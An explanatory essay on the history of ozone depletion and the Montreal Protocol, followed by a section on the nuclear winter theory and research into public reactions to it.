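Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Industrial chemists developed them around 1930 as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison anyone, and manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, puff up plastic foam and clean electronic parts. CFCs hardly react with anything and don't dissolve in rain, so nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. Over several years, air currents carry them up to where the ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

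Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps. First, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. Then a loose oxygen atom pulls that oxygen atom away, leaving the chlorine free to react with more ozone. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, because it drives the reaction without being used up. Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. A single chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, which is why gases present at less than one part per billion could matter.

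The process is much faster over Antarctica. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, encloses air so cold that clouds form in the dry stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is bound in harmless compounds, but these react on the cloud particles and release chlorine in a form that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, the freed chlorine destroys most of the ozone at those heights within weeks. The gases spread around the globe, so hair spray used in Ohio contributes to the loss over the South Pole.

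*Ozone past and future*, from UCAR, the American consortium that runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research, describes a simulation of a world that never controlled ozone-depleting gases. By 2065, two-thirds of the ozone present in 1980 is gone. At noon on a clear midsummer day across most of the United States, the UV index, a scale of how strongly the sun burns, rises from 10 to more than 30, and skin burns in five to seven minutes. This would have been a catastrophe for health and probably for farming, but the simulation did not test whether humanity would survive it.

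### The boycott of the spray can

The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published the theory in *Nature* in June 1974. The British scientist James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air even over remote oceans, in amounts close to the total industry had ever produced. Molina and Rowland asked where the gases would end up, and estimated that they would last 40 to 150 years and could build up to 10 to 30 times their level at the time. The article drew little notice until September, when they presented the work at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for an end to CFC releases.

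At the time, more than half the CFCs used in the United States went into aerosol cans, mainly hair sprays and deodorants. Newspapers and television covered the story, and in an episode of the comedy *All in the Family* a husband lectures his wife about her hair spray. Americans cut their demand for aerosols by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The federal government banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, after much of the market had already disappeared.

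The threat of skin cancer alone had not produced this reaction. In 1971 the physicist James McDonald told Congress that a fleet of supersonic airliners might thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Some congressmen made fun of McDonald, who also studied reports of flying saucers. Congress refused to fund the airliner, but mostly because of its cost and noise. In 1974 Americans heard much the same forecast about spray cans, which nearly all of them had in the bathroom, whereas few would ever have flown on a supersonic airliner.

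Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is There a Hole in the Ozone Layer of Your Climate Change?*, argues that blaming the spray can made a global threat personal by connecting it to a common household object. Giving up spray cans was also easy, because roll-on deodorants and pump sprays were on the same shelf, often from the same company, and were sometimes cheaper. The boycott is therefore weak evidence of how much people will sacrifice to protect the atmosphere.

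Industry fought the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Aerosol makers paid for the British meteorologist Richard Scorer to tour the United States and tell reporters that human activity was too slight to harm the atmosphere. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stressed that the theory was unproven. But in 1975 newspaper advertisements, it also promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that its products endangered health by depleting ozone. The promise required nothing of DuPont at the time because there was no such evidence, but it became awkward for the company in 1988.

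### The quiet years and the hole

After the 1978 ban, many Americans assumed the problem was over. Public attention dropped much as it had after the test ban, and again a partial remedy had removed the part of the danger that people could see. CFCs remained legal in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents, and most other countries still allowed them in sprays. By the mid-1980s, growth in these uses had brought world consumption back to about its level before the boycott.

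The scientific forecasts also became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at a steady rate, and its estimates kept changing as chemists measured the speed of the reactions more accurately.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
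| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

Anyone who read only the last of these could reasonably have thought the danger was exaggerated. Then in May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay in October, the Antarctic spring, had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to under 200. None of the models had predicted it. The modelers knew about chlorine but had left out the reactions on cloud particles and, like the mechanics in the car-trouble experiment, hadn't noticed the omission. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but the data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

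NASA soon turned the satellite readings into colored maps, which showed a dark patch over the South Pole growing from year to year. Scientists and reporters called it a hole. Kovac (2026), in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, gives the technical definition as the area where the reading drops below 220 Dobson units. The ozone layer there is still a third or more of its usual thickness. Meira Cartea notes that many people mistake the map for a photograph, although it is drawn from numerical data.

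On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries got an extra ten years. Members could not trade in CFCs with nonmembers, which gave other countries a reason to join.

When the delegates met in Montreal, nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. A NASA research plane was flying into it from Chile during the meeting, and the scientists announced their results two weeks after the signing. Ozone fell where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose, sometimes within a few miles. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their reasoning because it might turn out to have a natural cause. They relied instead on the models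 of slow global ozone loss, though the maps of the hole probably added to their sense of urgency.

The proof mattered more to what came next, because the 1987 cuts were too small. A rough calculation for the most common gas, CFC-12, gives the reason. In the mid-1980s the atmosphere held about 8 million tons of it. The gas lasts about a century, so natural processes removed about one hundredth each year:

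8,000,000 ÷ 100 = 80,000 tons

People were releasing roughly 400,000 tons a year. Half that amount would still have been two and a half times what the atmosphere could remove, so the total would have kept rising. The treaty's members agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996.

### Ungar's explanation

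The sociologist Sheldon Ungar wanted to know why the public had learned anything about ozone. Ungar's *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) begins with the "knowledge-ignorance paradox", in which everyone else is ignorant of a larger share of what is known as specialists learn more. Nobody can follow more than a few subjects, and people generally aren't embarrassed to know nothing about atmospheric chemistry. Ungar assumes widespread scientific illiteracy and treats any public understanding of a technical danger as an exception to be explained.

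Bridging metaphors helped the public understand ozone loss. People already knew from science fiction that a protective shield keeps a spaceship's crew safe until enemy fire gets through. Here the ozone layer was the shield, the sun's rays were the attack, and the shield had a hole in it. People who could follow *Star Trek* could understand this without knowing what a catalyst is. The metaphors gave them a mechanism, a villain and a remedy, which was to stop making the hole bigger.

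Ungar's other condition is a hot crisis, a threat that people feel as immediate, concrete and relevant to everyday life. Ozone loss met this condition through the risk of skin cancer. Most people know someone who has had cancer, and nearly everyone goes out in the sun, so people could discuss ozone when they packed for the beach or put a hat on a child. The surprising discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, a larger hole in 1987 and later warnings about the Arctic also gave them new reasons to talk about it.

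Ungar thought climate change met neither condition. Heat-trapping gases absorb infrared radiation on its way out to space, and popular culture offered no ready picture of this. The word "greenhouse" suggests a pleasant place to grow plants. For a few months in 1988, during a severe heat wave and drought in North America, climate change seemed like it might become a hot crisis, but concern faded when the weather improved. Ungar concluded in 2000 that the issue remained in a "public limbo."

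The theory has one clear advantage over the common view that people respond to the strength of the science. Sean Davis, a climate scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), points out in The Conversation's *Ozone hole is both environmental success story and global threat* (2018) that scientists in 1987 were less certain about the risks of CFCs than they now are about the risks of greenhouse gases. If the public responded to evidence alone, it should have responded more strongly to climate change than to ozone loss.

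But comparing two cases can't isolate the effect of a metaphor. Besides their imagery, ozone and climate differ in their causes, the cost of a solution, the number of industries involved and who suffers. Any of these could account for the difference.

### The rival explanations

The American boycott is a problem for Ungar's theory because it took place before there was any ozone hole to picture, so the image people now remember best played no part in it. Part of the theory still holds, because the terms "ozone shield" and "skin cancer" were both in the news by 1974 and the spray can made the threat part of daily life.

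Western Europe offers a rough test of how much the hole added. Europeans heard the same theory in 1974, but Britain, France and Italy, which had large CFC producers, did not ban the gases in sprays, and their consumers mostly kept buying the sprays. This changed in Britain after the hole was discovered. Friends of the Earth campaigned against CFC aerosols, Prince Charles announced in early 1988 that he had banned them from his household, and the main manufacturers promised the same month to give them up by the end of 1989. This fits Ungar's account, although by then British shoppers also had other reasons to switch, including a signed treaty and substitutes that American companies had used for ten years.

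Cheap substitutes explain why spray cans stopped using CFCs better than they explain the treaty, because in 1987 nobody was selling good replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. DuPont had started looking for them in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when it seemed that no further regulation was coming. It resumed in 1986. That September it supported an international limit on the growth of CFCs, partly because it feared that Congress would otherwise restrict only American producers. CFC sprays were already regulated in the United States, so DuPont also had reason to want its European competitors under the same rules.

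The timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs suggests that new evidence of ozone loss prompted it. In early 1988 three senators reminded the company of its promise from 1975, and on March 4 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 15 an international panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern latitudes as well as Antarctica. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. They brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it could afford to give them up. These events don't fit the claim in some accounts that DuPont supported the treaty so that it could sell more expensive substitutes.

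Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) draws the lesson that profitable substitutes are the best path to lower emissions, and recommends government support for research. Meira Cartea likewise observes that the same chemical companies profited from the alternatives to CFCs. Both are right about the outcome, and the new technology did make the rules affordable. But the history of DuPont's research suggests that the company wouldn't have developed the substitutes without the threat of regulation, because CFCs were cheap and worked well.

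Sunstein offers the simpler explanation that the American government took the lead because the treaty was an extraordinarily good bargain for it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the effects on the United States through 2165, in 1985 dollars.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 170 to 1 |
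| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 65 to 1 |

The second row matters most because it shows that the United States would have come out far ahead even if it had acted alone. Normally a country that cuts pollution pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, so each country waits for the others to act. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, which helped win over an administration that generally disliked regulation.

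The estimates depend on large assumptions about ultraviolet light, disease and the value of future lives over 180 years, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten and still favor the treaty. They also can't be separated from Ungar's account as neatly as Sunstein's argument suggests. Most of the estimated benefit came from the more than 5 million skin cancer deaths that the EPA expected the treaty to prevent, and skin cancer was also the disease that had frightened the public.

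It also mattered who would get ill. Skin cancer is most common among light-skinned people, many of whom live in the rich countries that made and used nearly all the CFCs. Citizens of those countries had a selfish reason to protect the ozone layer, and their governments could act without asking much of anyone else. With climate change, as Legal Planet notes, the likely victims are relatively poor and can't pay the wealthy emitters to stop.

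The evidence suggests that public concern, the boycott and the treaty had different causes. Ungar's metaphors are a good explanation of why a technical subject became familiar to people who never read about science, and of why concern lasted after 1985. The boycott happened largely because changing deodorants was easy. The American estimates and DuPont's position influenced the treaty more directly than public imagery did, though governments and companies knew that voters and customers were paying attention.

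### What people took the hole to mean

The image that made ozone loss easy to grasp, of spray cans punching a hole in the sky, was wrong in most of its details. The hole is a seasonal thinning of the ozone layer, mainly over Antarctica, and few of the people who feared it lived under it. These errors did little harm, because someone who believed in a literal hole would support the same ban on CFCs that an atmospheric chemist would.

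People went wrong when they applied the same picture to climate change. NCSE's *Misconception Monday*, a column from the US National Center for Science Education, describes the mistaken belief that the hole warms the planet by letting in more of the sun's heat. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which carries only a small part of the sun's energy. The planet warms because carbon dioxide and other gases trap heat on its way out. The mistake is easy to make because a hole in a roof does let in the sun, ozone loss and climate change both involve gases that people release into the air, and schools often teach the two together.

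In Spain, surveys asked people about the statement "climate change is a consequence of the hole in the ozone layer." In 2000, 59% called it completely or probably true. By 2013, 71.1% did, in a survey of 1,300 adults. Meira Cartea's article opens by saying that eight in ten Spaniards hold the belief, which is higher than the survey results it presents. Even 71% may be too high, since people with no firm opinion tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them. The increase is harder to explain this way, and it came during years when climate change received far more attention than ever before. Many Spaniards also named cancer as the main threat climate change poses to health.

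The idea that the ozone hole causes climate change does not seem to have come from journalists. According to The Open University, 55% of news stories on climate change referred to its causes, but few of these explained the greenhouse effect, and the coverage did not blame the ozone hole. Meira Cartea argues that people build their idea of a new danger from one they already have. Ozone had become a public issue about ten years before climate change, so people already had an explanation involving gases, the sky and the sun, and they used it when reporters did not explain the mechanism of climate change.

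The confusion is partly justified, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Hakai Magazine reports that research led by Michael Sigmond of Environment and Climate Change Canada attributes 30% of the warming between 1955 and 2005 to ozone-depleting substances. That is much more than Meira Cartea suggested when he called their contribution very limited. But these substances warmed the planet by trapping heat, which they would have done even without damaging the ozone layer.

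In *Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong*, Fleming, Hayes and colleagues used 77 interviews and two surveys of 1,013 and 1,820 Americans to examine whether the mistake weakens support for climate policy. They asked people whether smog, spray cans, toxic waste and the ozone hole were major causes of global warming, and combined the answers into a single measure. People who believed in these causes were on average 25% more likely to support climate policy, even after the researchers controlled for political ideology and general knowledge of the subject. Those who blamed natural variation were 7% less likely to support it.

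So people can hold a wrong belief and still support the right policy, at least when the question is as general as whether to reduce carbon emissions. We can't tell from the survey whether the belief produced the support, because someone who cares about the environment may say yes to every item that sounds like pollution. Fleming and colleagues also warn that people who confuse the two problems may think climate change is easy to fix. Someone who remembers ozone as a problem that went away when spray cans changed has little reason to expect that climate change involves power stations, cars, steel and farming. People who think this way may want action but put their effort into the wrong thing, or lose interest when they hear that the ozone hole is closing.

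### Why ozone did not divide the parties

In May 1987, four months before the signing, newspapers reported that President Reagan's interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had proposed "personal protection" in the form of hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to a strong treaty. Hodel protested that he had only wanted the president to see all the options, but the proposal drew immediate ridicule. Environmentalists appeared before the press in hats and dark glasses and asked who would put sunglasses on the fish and the cattle. Within days the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging the president to seek a strong agreement. Reagan, who had had skin cancers removed from his nose, sided with the State Department and the EPA. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in March 1988.

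Hodel's proposal failed partly because recommending hats conceded that ozone loss was dangerous. The only remaining dispute was over who should bear the burden, and few voters wanted it to be them. Political leaders on the left and right also agreed to an unusual degree. Reagan was the leading conservative of the period, and his ally Margaret Thatcher, a trained chemist, took up the cause in Britain in 1988. Conservatives who looked to their leaders for a position therefore heard the same thing that liberals did.

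Sceptics raised a more serious objection in the 1990s. Dixy Lee Ray, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in *Trashing the Planet* (1990) that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs do, and the radio host Rush Limbaugh repeated the argument to a very large audience. Chlorine from volcanoes mostly dissolves in water and rains out before reaching the stratosphere. Measurements in the stratosphere also showed fluorine compounds rising along with the chlorine, as one would expect if both came from CFCs.

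Political attacks on ozone science did not reverse the American phaseout of CFCs. In February 1992, after NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phaseout, and President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. No Arctic hole appeared that spring, and sceptics accused NASA of scaremongering. That autumn Bush mocked the Democratic candidate for vice president, Al Gore, as "Ozone Man", but he did not reverse his decision. In September 1995 Republicans in the House of Representatives held a hearing at which sceptics attacked the science, and two of them introduced bills to repeal or delay the phaseout, neither of which passed. Three weeks after the hearing, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had done earlier work on how ozone breaks down.

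By then the companies that might have paid for a longer fight had built factories for the substitutes and would have lost money if CFCs had come back. The sceptics had also moved on to climate change. Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a pamphlet from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group in Washington, used ozone as a warning against the Kyoto climate treaty. It complained that a "large research bureaucracy" had once again produced a supposed consensus. Yet CEI's *Ozone Depletion's Lessons for Global Warming* conceded that people had contributed at least something to ozone depletion. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces how opponents of regulation tried out arguments on ozone that they later used with more success on climate.

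The scientific consensus had taken deliberate work. In the 1970s each country assessed the science for itself, and British official reports were noticeably calmer than American ones. In 1985, about 150 scientists from several countries wrote a joint assessment, sponsored by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme and other agencies. A delegate could no longer answer the American report by quoting a British one. The Protocol then made the practice permanent by having expert panels review the science, the effects of ozone loss and the available technology at least every four years. Engineers from industry sat on the technology panel, and they often found that companies could replace CFCs sooner than expected.

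The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes the scientific assessments as direct input to the treaty. Governments used them that way in London and Copenhagen, where they tightened the limits soon after new findings came in. People who want an international panel on AI often cite this example. The assessments did not settle everything on their own, since DuPont held out for more than two years after the 1985 assessment. They worked best when there were also new measurements, few producers and a treaty that could be changed without starting again.

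### The state of recovery in 2026

Members of the Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has fallen slowly since, because the CFCs already released take decades to break down. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the official forecast from the 2022 assessment. If current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) describes the assessment as the work of hundreds of experts.

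The last two ozone holes gave opposite impressions. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s. The ozone deficit over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons (WMO, 2026), compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It covered an average of 9.6 million square miles between September 7 and October 13, more than twice the area of the United States, and ozone over the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units.

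Weather caused most of the difference. NOAA (2026) reports that the polar vortex was unusually large and strong in 2026, so more air became cold enough to form the clouds that speed up ozone loss. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. Anyone who followed only the headlines could have concluded in 2025 that the problem was nearly over and in 2026 that the treaty had failed, though the trend over decades supports neither conclusion.

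An exemption in the Protocol poses a slower threat to the recovery. The Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are now delaying the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions and spacecraft debris could delay it by up to ten years, into the 2070s.

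Enforcement depends on measuring such leaks. In 2018 scientists noticed that CFC-11, one of the banned gases, was declining more slowly than it should have been. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, which they could do because monitoring stations happened to be downwind, in South Korea and Japan. The emissions then fell. At Kigali in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for developing countries over the next three years, but not on the terms for new stations in the parts of the world that have few.

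## Nuclear winter, a catastrophe known only from models

Measurements at Halley Bay showed ozone modelers that they had left something out. Nobody can correct a forecast of nuclear winter that way, because the only full test would be a nuclear war. According to the theory, smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to chill the planet and ruin harvests for years. Americans first read about it in a Sunday magazine in October 1983, weeks before the scientific paper appeared. Researchers still disagree about how much of the smoke would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling.

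### From burning cities to failed harvests

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the effects of nuclear war from the explosion to the food supply. The flash of heat from a nuclear weapon can start fires miles away, and the blast wave starts others by wrecking buildings and leaving smoldering rubble. Where there is enough fuel, these fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upward.

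The height the soot reaches largely determines the damage. Rain and snow remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the black particles, and the warmed air around them rises and carries them higher. The land beneath the soot would cool quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall patterns would shift. Crops can fail without a hard freeze, since a few degrees of cooling may leave grain too little time to ripen.

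The theory gave people far from any target a reason to fear a nuclear war. Fallout from weapons tests had already crossed borders, but in small doses. A famine caused by smoke could kill large numbers of people in countries that had no nuclear weapons and no part in the quarrel. It could also reach the attacker. Even if a first strike destroyed every enemy missile, smoke from the enemy's cities might starve the country that launched it. Researchers call this "self-assured destruction", according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

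### An announcement ahead of the paper

The research began with Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and the instruments showed that the dusty air was warmer than usual and the ground much colder. Carl Sagan, an astronomer on the mission, began working with James Pollack and Brian Toon to find out whether dust could cool the Earth too, first after volcanic eruptions and then after the asteroid impact that may have killed the dinosaurs. In 1982 the ozone chemist Paul Crutzen and his colleague John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would produce vast amounts of smoke, which they calculated would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99%.

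Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman joined Sagan, Pollack and Toon, and the group became known by its initials as TTAPS. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) credits Turco with the phrase "nuclear winter". In the group's main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, sunlight fell to a few percent of normal and temperatures on land dropped to −25°C (−13°F).

Sagan was by then famous for the television series *Cosmos*. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes how Sagan planned the announcement. In April 1983 other scientists reviewed the results at an informal meeting, and Sagan then submitted the paper to *Science*. He also hired a public relations firm. On October 30 *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, ran his article with paintings of the Earth disappearing under cloud. The next day about 500 people attended a conference in Washington, with some 100 media representatives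 and a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. *Science* published the paper in December.

Sagan made his best argument for publicity in a second *Parade* article, in 1984. He compared the world's arsenals to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which can't deter anyone who doesn't know it exists. If a first strike would be suicidal, leaders on both sides had to learn this before a crisis. Few of them read *Science*, and few of the voters who might put pressure on them did. Publicity also did little harm to the science, since the public heard the results only about two months before publication and after an informal review.

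Critics objected more to what Sagan did with the results. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan (1983) used them to argue for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons, and raised the possibility of human extinction. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a critic's blog, collects some of the reactions. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity." Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer". But Ross notes that Teller stressed the uncertainties and did not directly contradict the finding that the climate might cool.

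A scientist's political aims do not make a calculation wrong. But Sagan asked governments to redesign their defenses based on a first, very simple model, even though he had written in the same *Foreign Affairs* article that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than others. By emphasizing extinction, he also made the theory's reputation depend on the part most likely to change.

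The campaign gave ordinary readers little to do, whereas people worried about ozone had been able to buy a different deodorant. *Parade* suggested writing to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and offered to deliver the letters.

### Nuclear autumn

The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. It had no winds or seasons and could allow only roughly for the heat stored in the oceans, which would warm the land near them. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, drew on a three-dimensional model that included all three, and the cooling was milder and more uneven. They thought "nuclear fall" was a better name. According to Powell, they still expected the war to cause major crop failures, especially if it came in spring, but thought it would probably not kill everyone.

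This changed little for people in countries outside the war, because the danger to them had always been famine. In the American press, though, the theory seemed to have collapsed. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in *The Wall Street Journal*, Seitz (1986) declared it dead and grouped it with the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". Other scientists drew the opposite conclusion from the same years of work. Malone, in *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to *The Scientist*, held that a three-year study by 300 scientists from more than 30 countries had resolved the issue in 1985. Ross largely sides with Malone, because the large studies that followed TTAPS predicted less extreme temperatures but still found that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling.

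Ozone forecasts had also grown milder in the early 1980s, before the ozone hole was discovered. Nuclear winter researchers could not expect a similar discovery and could test only parts of their theory. Science Musings (1986) reported that late in 1986 government scientists burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure how much sunlight it blocked. The experiment provided data on forest smoke, but a forest contains none of the plastic, asphalt and oil that would burn in a city.

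The revised, milder forecasts gave scientific opponents a new argument but hardly changed the public's image of nuclear winter. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Powell quotes, judged that by 1986 nuclear winter had "gained a permanent place in the popular political imagination."

### What *The Day After* changed

On November 20, 1983, three weeks after Sagan's first article, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, puts the audience at about 100 million. Campaigners who wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons (a "nuclear freeze") organized viewing parties, hoping to win recruits. Conservatives predicted hysteria. Volunteers staffed hotlines for distraught viewers, but few people called.

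The film did not depict nuclear winter. Sagan said in a televised discussion afterward that a real war would be worse. Studies of the audience therefore show how people responded to a vivid picture of nuclear war, and only indirectly how they responded to the theory.

The largest of these studies found almost no change in opinion. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey that reached 510 people on the evening of the broadcast, before the film, and 418 after it. Support for a freeze did not change, nor did beliefs about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The one significant shift favored Reagan. The share who declined to say whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the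 published version of the survey, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

The survey had two weaknesses. With samples of that size, a shift of less than about six or seven percentage points could easily be chance, so the survey could not rule out small effects. The people interviewed before the film had also already been exposed to weeks of publicity about it.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, avoided the second problem by interviewing people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. They found substantial changes. Nuclear war was more on people's minds, and fewer wanted to survive one. People felt less able to prevent a war but were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. Many of these changes appeared even among people who had not watched, which suggests that the controversy caused some of them.

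Two smaller studies help reconcile these results. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, questioned 370 students eight days before the film and ten days after. Those who watched became more anxious and more convinced of the harm a nuclear war would do, but their views on arms control stayed the same. Those views depended on what students thought of Soviet intentions and the need for nuclear superiority, and the film addressed neither. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after. Viewers were more likely to name nuclear issues as a primary concern, but they did not rate nuclear war as more important when asked to compare it with inflation, unemployment or crime.

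So the film affected how people felt about nuclear war much more than what they wanted done about it. Even most of the worry may have predated the film. When *Time* magazine's pollsters asked Americans an identically worded question in 1983, the share who said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51% in June, 59% in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% in December, after both the film and Sagan's campaign. Attitudes toward survival changed more. Powell reports that the share of Americans who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53% in 1982 to 63% in 1985.

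The film's most important viewer was Reagan, who saw it a month early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, counts the film among the events of that fall that led to a reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect, since Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defense. In the same weeks, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for an attack, so we cannot tell from Reagan's diary entry how much the film contributed to the reversal.

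### One minute of explanation

Forty years later, an experiment tested the effect of telling people about nuclear winter. For *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023), Paul Ingram of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons from an online panel in January 2023. Half the participants in each country first answered questions about nuclear winter and spent a minute looking at two graphics about its causes and possible death toll. The other half were not shown this material. Everyone then read mock news reports in which Russia explodes three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, and said how far they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

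The table shows how many people supported a nuclear strike, out of about 750 in each half. The rows for everyone else are the totals minus the party supporters.

| Participants | Saw nothing | Saw the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 158 | 131 |
| Democrats | 96 | 66 |
| Everyone else | 62 | 65 |
| Britain, all | 157 | 135 |
| Conservatives | 38 | 27 |
| Everyone else | 119 | 108 |

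Ingram reports that support fell by 16% in the United States and 13% in Britain in relative terms, or by 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. Ingram describes the results as statistically significant at the 95% level, but on these figures neither country's difference passes the usual two-sided test on its own. The combined difference does pass, with support falling from 21.0% to 17.7%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in forty.

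In the United States, support fell only among Democrats, whose party held the presidency. The groups were small, and Britain showed no such sharp division, so the experiment would need to be repeated before drawing conclusions about parties.

It is uncertain whether a minute of explanation changed opinion more than a two-hour film did. Part of the contrast comes from the sample sizes, because the 1983 telephone survey would probably have missed a change of three points. Ingram also asked for an opinion minutes after showing the graphics, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted. The control group saw nothing, so thinking about mass death for a minute might have had the same effect without any mention of climate.

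Still, there is good reason to expect the graphics to work better. Reagan said *The Day After* "didn't say anything we didn't already know", and he was right about the horror of nuclear war. But few of Ingram's participants knew about the famine. Only 9.1% of the Americans and 5.4% of the Britons claimed a good understanding of nuclear winter from the 1980s debates, and fewer had learned about it from recent coverage or research. The famine was also directly relevant to the choice they faced, since a nuclear strike that might escalate could starve people on their own side.

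### The dispute over soot

Research revived in 2007, when Toon, Turco and others used climate models to show that even a war between India and Pakistan might cool the whole planet. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia, which supplied the numbers for Ingram's graphics, estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. These totals depend heavily on what the modelers assume about soot, and also on whether countries keep trading food.

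Most researchers agree on what a large amount of soot would do in the stratosphere, but they disagree about whether that much would get there. Estimating the amount means multiplying several quantities, including how much fuel the targets contain, what share of it burns, how much soot each burned ton gives off and what share of the soot rises high enough. If researchers knew each of these four only to within a factor of two, the estimate could be 16 times too high or too low (2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

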